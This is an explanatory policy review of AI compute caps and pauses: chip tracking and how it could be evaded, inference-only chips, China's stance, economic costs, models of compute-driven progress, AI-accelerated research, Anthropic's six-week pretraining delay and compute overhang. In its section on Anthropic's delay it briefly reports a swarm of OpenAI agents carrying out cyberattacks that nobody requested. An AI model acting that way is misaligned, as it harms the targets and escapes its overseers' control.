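These times count only chip use. Real projects take longer because researchers need the results of one experiment before they design the next, and an evader would have to spread chips over many sites. Even so, finding 99.9% of chips would make a secret advance very slow, but finding 97% would not. The table suggests that a few percent of the world's compute might be enough, although the working group argues that an evader would need a significant fraction of it for months or years, barring an unforeseen breakthrough in methods.

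Critics also object to the methods a government would need for enforcement. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at a November panel on advanced AI, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause, and the technology entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state." This objection is strong against a ban on all AI training, which people can do on a home computer, but weaker against a cap on very large runs. A site with 57,000 H100-equivalents draws about 46 MW for its computing equipment alone, so inspectors can look for it without searching anyone's home.

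A lower cap would be harder to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that stealing or diverting enough chips becomes easier when a violation requires fewer of them, though it finds no cluster size at which enforcement suddenly fails. The paper describes secret factories for frontier chips as infeasible today, and suggests tracking chipmaking equipment as well at lower thresholds.

### Is the present stock already enough?

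A halt to production leaves 57 million H100-equivalents in use. China has a tenth of them, which could in principle do the larger project's calculations in three weeks. A country that openly withdrew from an agreement could use its chips without hiding them, so a pause that relied only on counting chips could collapse very quickly. The hardwired pause would reduce this risk by retiring the old chips, but not until replacements were ready.

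The danger also depends on when a pause begins. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the last steps toward dangerous AI will take less time than earlier ones because each model helps build the next. A pause that begins close to the danger point therefore leaves other countries less time to react to a violation. If developers have already trained a dangerous model, limits on training come too late. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says governments would then have to focus on inference, the running of the model, including who runs it and for what.

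A pause on AI training weakens over time if factories keep making training chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* shows that as the world's compute grows, a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, even if everyone else obeys. An evader who hides 0.1% of the world's chips would at first need 5.6 years to finish a large secret project. If compute grew 2.6-fold a year for five years, the same hidden share could finish it in 17 days. Growth may not last that long, but the possibility is a good reason to combine a training cap with a production cap.

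If nobody trusted the monitoring, governments could turn chips off and let rival inspectors check that they stayed off. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort because it would also end the economic benefits of running existing models.

### Could inference chips still speed up AI research?

AI systems running on chips that can't train anything can still contribute to AI research to some extent. They can write code, read papers, propose experiments and generate text for training a different model. Under a hardwired pause this research labor would stay plentiful, but testing its ideas on a large model would require training chips, so the pause would slow experiments far more than other research work.

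Adapters are a possible loophole. The usual way to train one needs calculations that a chip like the HC1 may not support, but an evader could try many random changes to an adapter, run the model with each and keep those that help. This is inefficient, and an adapter can change a model only to a limited extent. Regulators could limit the size of adapters or forbid them, but they would then have no easy way to fix a dangerous flaw in an approved model, short of making new chips.

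A cheaper version would keep existing chips and monitor them to verify that they run only permitted models. For example, inspectors could repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the results. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying only on this method. The alternative, verifying that training stays within agreed limits, is technically harder but would let some training continue, so developers of weather or medical models would have good reason to prefer it.

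### Would China agree?

The hardwired pause report mostly sets this question aside. It assumes a "pause-willing" world, in which leaders would prefer to pause if they were confident that others were pausing too, or that they would detect cheating in time. Krueger's claim that the plan works "without trusting China" is fair in that inspectors would replace trust, but China would still have to let the inspectors in.

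Chinese experts have so far shown little interest. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) reports that Chinese AI researchers rejected American calls for a slowdown and preferred targeted safeguards. Some suspect the motives of American companies. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days before it urged developers in June to slow down.

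China also has reason to dislike a freeze, because stopping production now would fix the American lead in compute at about seven to one. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade. But China might do worse without a deal, since the American share of the world's compute is still rising. A freeze would be least attractive to China if it expects its chip industry to catch up in the 2030s.

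The AI Futures Project and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagree about whether to attempt a pause. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the United States should pause at once to show China that it is serious, then negotiate, and resume as slowly as it safely can if the talks fail. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a domestic limit would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have fewer advanced American models to copy and fewer methods to steal.

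Past agreements offer mixed evidence. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, won nearly universal participation. When some factories in eastern China broke the rules in the 2010s, scientists detected their emissions in the atmosphere, and these later fell. But industry had substitutes for most uses of those chemicals, and no country expected a military advantage from making more of them. Nuclear weapons are closer to AI in that respect. Inspections and controls on enrichment equipment have probably kept the number of nuclear states low, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb.

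### What would it cost?

Krueger says a hardwired pause would not tank the American economy, and the design protects much of what customers now pay for. Inference uses only about a third of AI's power, so inference capacity could triple if companies stopped training and experiments and used all their chips to answer requests. That is as much as 14 months of growth at the current rate. Specialized chips could later provide the same service with less electricity.

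Investors would still lose a great deal. Nvidia's chief executive estimated in March that the company would sell at least $1 trillion of its two newest chip families through 2027, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). A ban on training chips would end those sales. Factories could make inference-only chips instead, but those would take time to design, and customers might need far fewer of them. Investors value AI developers on the assumption that models will get much better, and computing infrastructure accounted for 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, so a sudden halt could cause a recession even if every chatbot kept working.

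The largest drawback of a cap would be the lost progress, including any medical treatments that better models would have found. Neither the size of this loss nor the size of the benefit is known, because nobody knows what those models would do.

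## How much less computing slows AI progress

A limit on compute slows AI progress only to the extent that progress depends on compute. Developers improve their models by training them on more chips and by finding better methods, and AI now helps find those methods. If finding them requires large experiments, a chip shortage slows both kinds of improvement. If it mostly requires ideas and code, AI can supply plenty of both, and better methods can partly make up for the missing chips.

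### From compute to capability

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a simple model of how slower growth in computing affects AI progress. It measures capability by time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the time horizon for software tasks at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

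The model has four steps:

1. Time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the quality of the algorithms *A*, so *Y* = *F*(*AC*). A method that gets the same result with half as many calculations doubles *A*.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute *E*. The rate of improvement is d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*. A larger *λ* means that extra experiments help more, and a larger *β* means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly.
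3. When *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. At that point the extra experiments just offset the growing difficulty.
4. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's compute, both grow at the same rate *g*.

Together these give:

**growth of time horizon = *γ*(1 + *λ*/*β*) × *g***

Here *γ* is the percentage rise in time horizon when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Compute and time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues conclude that *γ* is constant. Growth in time horizon is then proportional to growth in compute.

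One estimate puts *γ* at about 0.45 and *λ*/*β* at about 0.95, so time horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute. For the time horizon to double every seven months, or 1.71 times a year, compute must double 1.94 times a year, which is 3.8-fold growth. If compute doubled half as often, growing a little under twofold a year, the time horizon would double every 14 months. After four years, an AI that starts with eight-hour tasks would reach tasks of five and a half working months at the faster pace and about two working weeks at the slower one.

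A one-time loss of compute has a more limited effect. If a year-long halt to American data center construction put world compute seven months behind, capability would be at most seven months behind too, because developers would have the compute they would otherwise have had seven months earlier, plus everything they had learned since. (The limit could be higher if the halt hit the leading developers harder than everyone else.)

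### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If *γ* is constant and the algorithms don't change, a graph of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but use nearly the same methods. The researchers estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

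One slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well, with an *R*² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The lines flattened for the largest models, possibly in part because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, leaving the largest with little data for their size. Adjusting for this raised the *R*² to 0.949, and allowing the lines to curve raised it to 0.972.

The test uses only two families of models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive. It also covers only the first step of the model. Because the test holds algorithms fixed, it can't show whether better algorithms come mainly from experiments or from researchers, and the effect of a compute limit depends heavily on that.

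The same data imply that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. Algorithmic progress could therefore add modestly to the gains from new chips, or it could matter far more than the chips do.

### How long the delays could be

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's forecast of its computing budget, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

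| Milestone | Effect of slower compute growth |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | About 2 years later |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 2033 instead of 2029 |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years later |
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability, if extra compute helps less and less | 7 years later |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows. The last row uses the curved line from the Llama and Qwen data. If that curve is real, a given slowdown causes much longer delays.

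Computing growth may slow without any new government rule, as it does in this forecast. Investors want to see returns before they spend hundreds of billions more, and larger projects take longer to build, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues. A cap would add no delay if it allowed as much growth as investors would have funded anyway.

The dates already look too late. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts recent growth in time horizons at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, although METR's own researchers find the newest models increasingly hard to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Under the model, that pace would require compute to grow about 13-fold a year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) finds that compute spending is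 growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Cheaper chips make compute grow faster than spending, but not nearly enough to reach 13-fold.

### AI that helps to build AI

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits progress and labor doesn't, and their model leaves out researchers. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity," a runaway process in which AI keeps improving its own algorithms without more chips. They chose it partly because it keeps the mathematics simple.

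METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence that AI progress can accelerate for reasons other than faster growth in computing. Over 11 weeks, METR's team studied Anthropic's internal data on models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the METR team's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The team is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

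The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an estimate of about 1.9 times when unreleased models are included, up from an earlier figure of about 1.7. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

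*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) roughly estimates that AI has to speed up researchers tenfold to double the overall pace of AI progress. If training compute and algorithms each supplied half of the old pace, and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. New algorithms need both labor and experiments, and if the two matter equally, tripling the pace without extra experiments takes 3² = 9 times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate from nine to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

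Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a similar formula, in which algorithmic progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged and algorithms again supplying half of the old pace, it gives:

| Speed-up of research labor | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 1.3× | 1.15× |
| 4× | 2.1× | 1.6× |
| 10× | 3.5× | 2.3× |

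The first row matches an earlier estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering raised overall progress by only about 15%. The last row is close to METR's finding before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find.

Tadepalli doubts that AI accounts for most of the acceleration. When researchers work faster, a company has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and counting those chips lowers AI's share to less than half. METR's confidence is about training compute, so it doesn't resolve how much of the acceleration comes from AI. The answer matters for policy because a limit on compute would prevent the extra experiments, but researchers would still work faster.

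METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives direct evidence on researchers' speed from a small randomized trial. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The trial was a pilot with a single task, which suits AI well because anyone can check the result by timing the script.

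### How far compute still limits research

Whitfill and colleagues tested their assumption by adding human researchers to the model. They used an estimate that labor accounts for about two thirds of research input at OpenAI, where staff grows 1.6-fold a year. In this version, halving compute growth slows time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Human labor makes little difference because companies can't hire nearly as fast as they can buy chips.

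AI labor can grow much faster. If it multiplied the effective research workforce by ten every year, the same formula would give a slowdown of only about 27%. Progress without the limit would also be much faster, so a government would need a far stricter limit to hold it to a given pace.

AI systems that do research also run on chips, so losing compute can reduce a developer's research labor. If a developer lost nine tenths of its research compute but kept all its labor, algorithmic progress would slow by a factor of 10^0.45, or 2.8, in Tadepalli's formula. If AI did nearly all the work and the number of AI researchers also fell by nine tenths, progress would slow tenfold. Automation therefore makes chips less important while AI assists human researchers, but can make them more important again once AI has replaced most of the human labor. The developer would also have less compute for training,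 which would slow progress further in both cases.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The finding also applies to a company whose compute is still growing fast, so it is little help in predicting what would happen if a cap stopped that growth.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

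AI developers can also slow down without giving up any chips. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing," by which he meant giving companies time to make their models safe while training continues. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons: AI had started to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time to work on making AI behave as intended (alignment).

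He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that today's models can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, he proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself.

Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and is meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

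The AI Futures Project's model gives a much smaller number. It projects that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Most of the gap comes from what Anthropic didn't stop:

- Researchers can keep running experiments, and the chips set aside for the big run can help. Final training runs use only a small part of research and development compute anyway.
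- Anthropic can keep improving its existing models and using them for research.
- The postponed run can start with better methods. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, six weeks of progress makes each calculation about 16% more productive.

Although the pause has little effect on capability, it serves its stated purpose by giving Anthropic six more weeks to secure its next model before that model exists. However, it is a poor way to gain the year or two that Amodei wants, and it doesn't slow Anthropic's competitors.

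A waiting period before a company uses a new model for research would cause a longer delay. Anthropic will try 14 days as an experiment, and Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for a law. Lifland reports these median projections, which assume that the rule stays in place throughout:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
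| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period works better than postponing one training run because it delays the help that each new model gives to the next, and it does this for every model. The projections for the longer period assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. All the projections are very uncertain. They come from a forecasting model in which AI speeds up its own development, so someone who doubts that feedback should expect a smaller effect.

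### Chips that pile up during a pause

A pause on training can end in a jump in AI capabilities if factories keep making chips. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for this. The restriction must end suddenly, because a government lifts it or someone evades it, and developers must be able to catch up to roughly where they would have been without it.

Suppose governments stop training and experiments for two years while the world's chips keep multiplying by 2.6 a year. When the pause ends, developers have 6.8 times as much compute. With Whitfill and colleagues' figures:

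| | Time horizon compared with the start |
|---|---|
| After two years without a pause | 5.4× |
| After a two-year pause, before any new training | 1× |
| After the first training runs on the larger stock of chips | 2.4× |

The first new AI models would make up about half of the lost progress, measured in doublings. The other half depends on algorithms that nobody discovered during the pause. Developers would then have 6.8 times as many chips for experiments as before, and in the model, algorithms close half of any gap within months. Much of the two-year delay could be gone after a year or so. If researchers kept working on theory during the pause, the jump in progress when it ended would be larger.

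If governments had also stopped chip production, there would be no stock of chips to release, and growth would resume from the old level about two years late.

In practice the stock of chips might be less than 6.8 times as large. Developers buy chips partly with revenue, and *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that revenue at leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Customers would probably spend less on models that had stopped improving, and investors would hesitate to pay for chips that nobody could use for training. Developers would also have to divert chips from serving paying customers before starting a huge training run.

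The risk of a jump is a reason to lift a restriction gradually. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends rising caps or variable-rate taxes rather than an absolute pause. Nobody knows in advance when a slowdown would be most useful, and a pause that comes too early stops progress while models are still too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, time horizon would double every 23 months if a rising cap let compute for training and experiments grow by 50% a year. Unused chips would still accumulate, but a government could allow their use in stages.

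### Stopping chips or stopping their use

Limits on chip production and limits on use have almost opposite strengths:

| | Limit on chip production | Limit on what developers may do with chips |
|---|---|---|
| First effect | Slow, because existing chips keep working | As soon as companies obey |
| AI services for customers | Limited by the existing stock | Can expand, because they get the freed chips |
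| If the limit ends suddenly | Growth restarts from a lower level | Progress can jump |
| What inspectors have to check | A few factories | What each large site is computing |

Of the limits on computing, only those on how companies use it could slow AI within months. Lifland and colleagues propose that companies use at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so they would gain little by hiding work on better models inside it. The proposal still allows for about another 5% to leak over from the safety work.

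If developers now spend about two thirds of their compute on capability, as in Dean and Larsen's example, reducing that share to 10% would cut the compute spent on capability by a factor of 6.6. A company whose compute quadruples every year would regain the old level in about 16 months. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, capability would gradually fall up to 16 months behind where it would otherwise have been, and progress would then continue at its old rate. A fixed percentage therefore causes a one-time loss, and slowing growth permanently would require lowering the percentage every year.

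Another weakness of fixed shares, according to Lifland and colleagues, is that most of the extra time comes early, when models are less capable. They would prefer to have it later, when the risks are greater and AI can help more with safety. They propose instead that companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would slow progress less at first and more as AI took over the research, which makes it easier to accept for people who doubt that AI will do so.

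Both rules leave loopholes. A company could generate training data before a pause and use it afterwards, or pay an outside firm to generate it on chips that count as serving customers. Even if companies had to use all their chips to answer requests, engineers could make the models run more efficiently. The think tank IFP suggests a conditional version, which would move compute from automated research to serving customers only after that research passes a danger threshold.

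Governments can't enforce limits on use without knowing what companies do with their chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company allocates its compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee the agents involved. Lifland and colleagues would also give auditors access to companies' internal systems, because a company could evade the limits by labeling a training experiment as something else.
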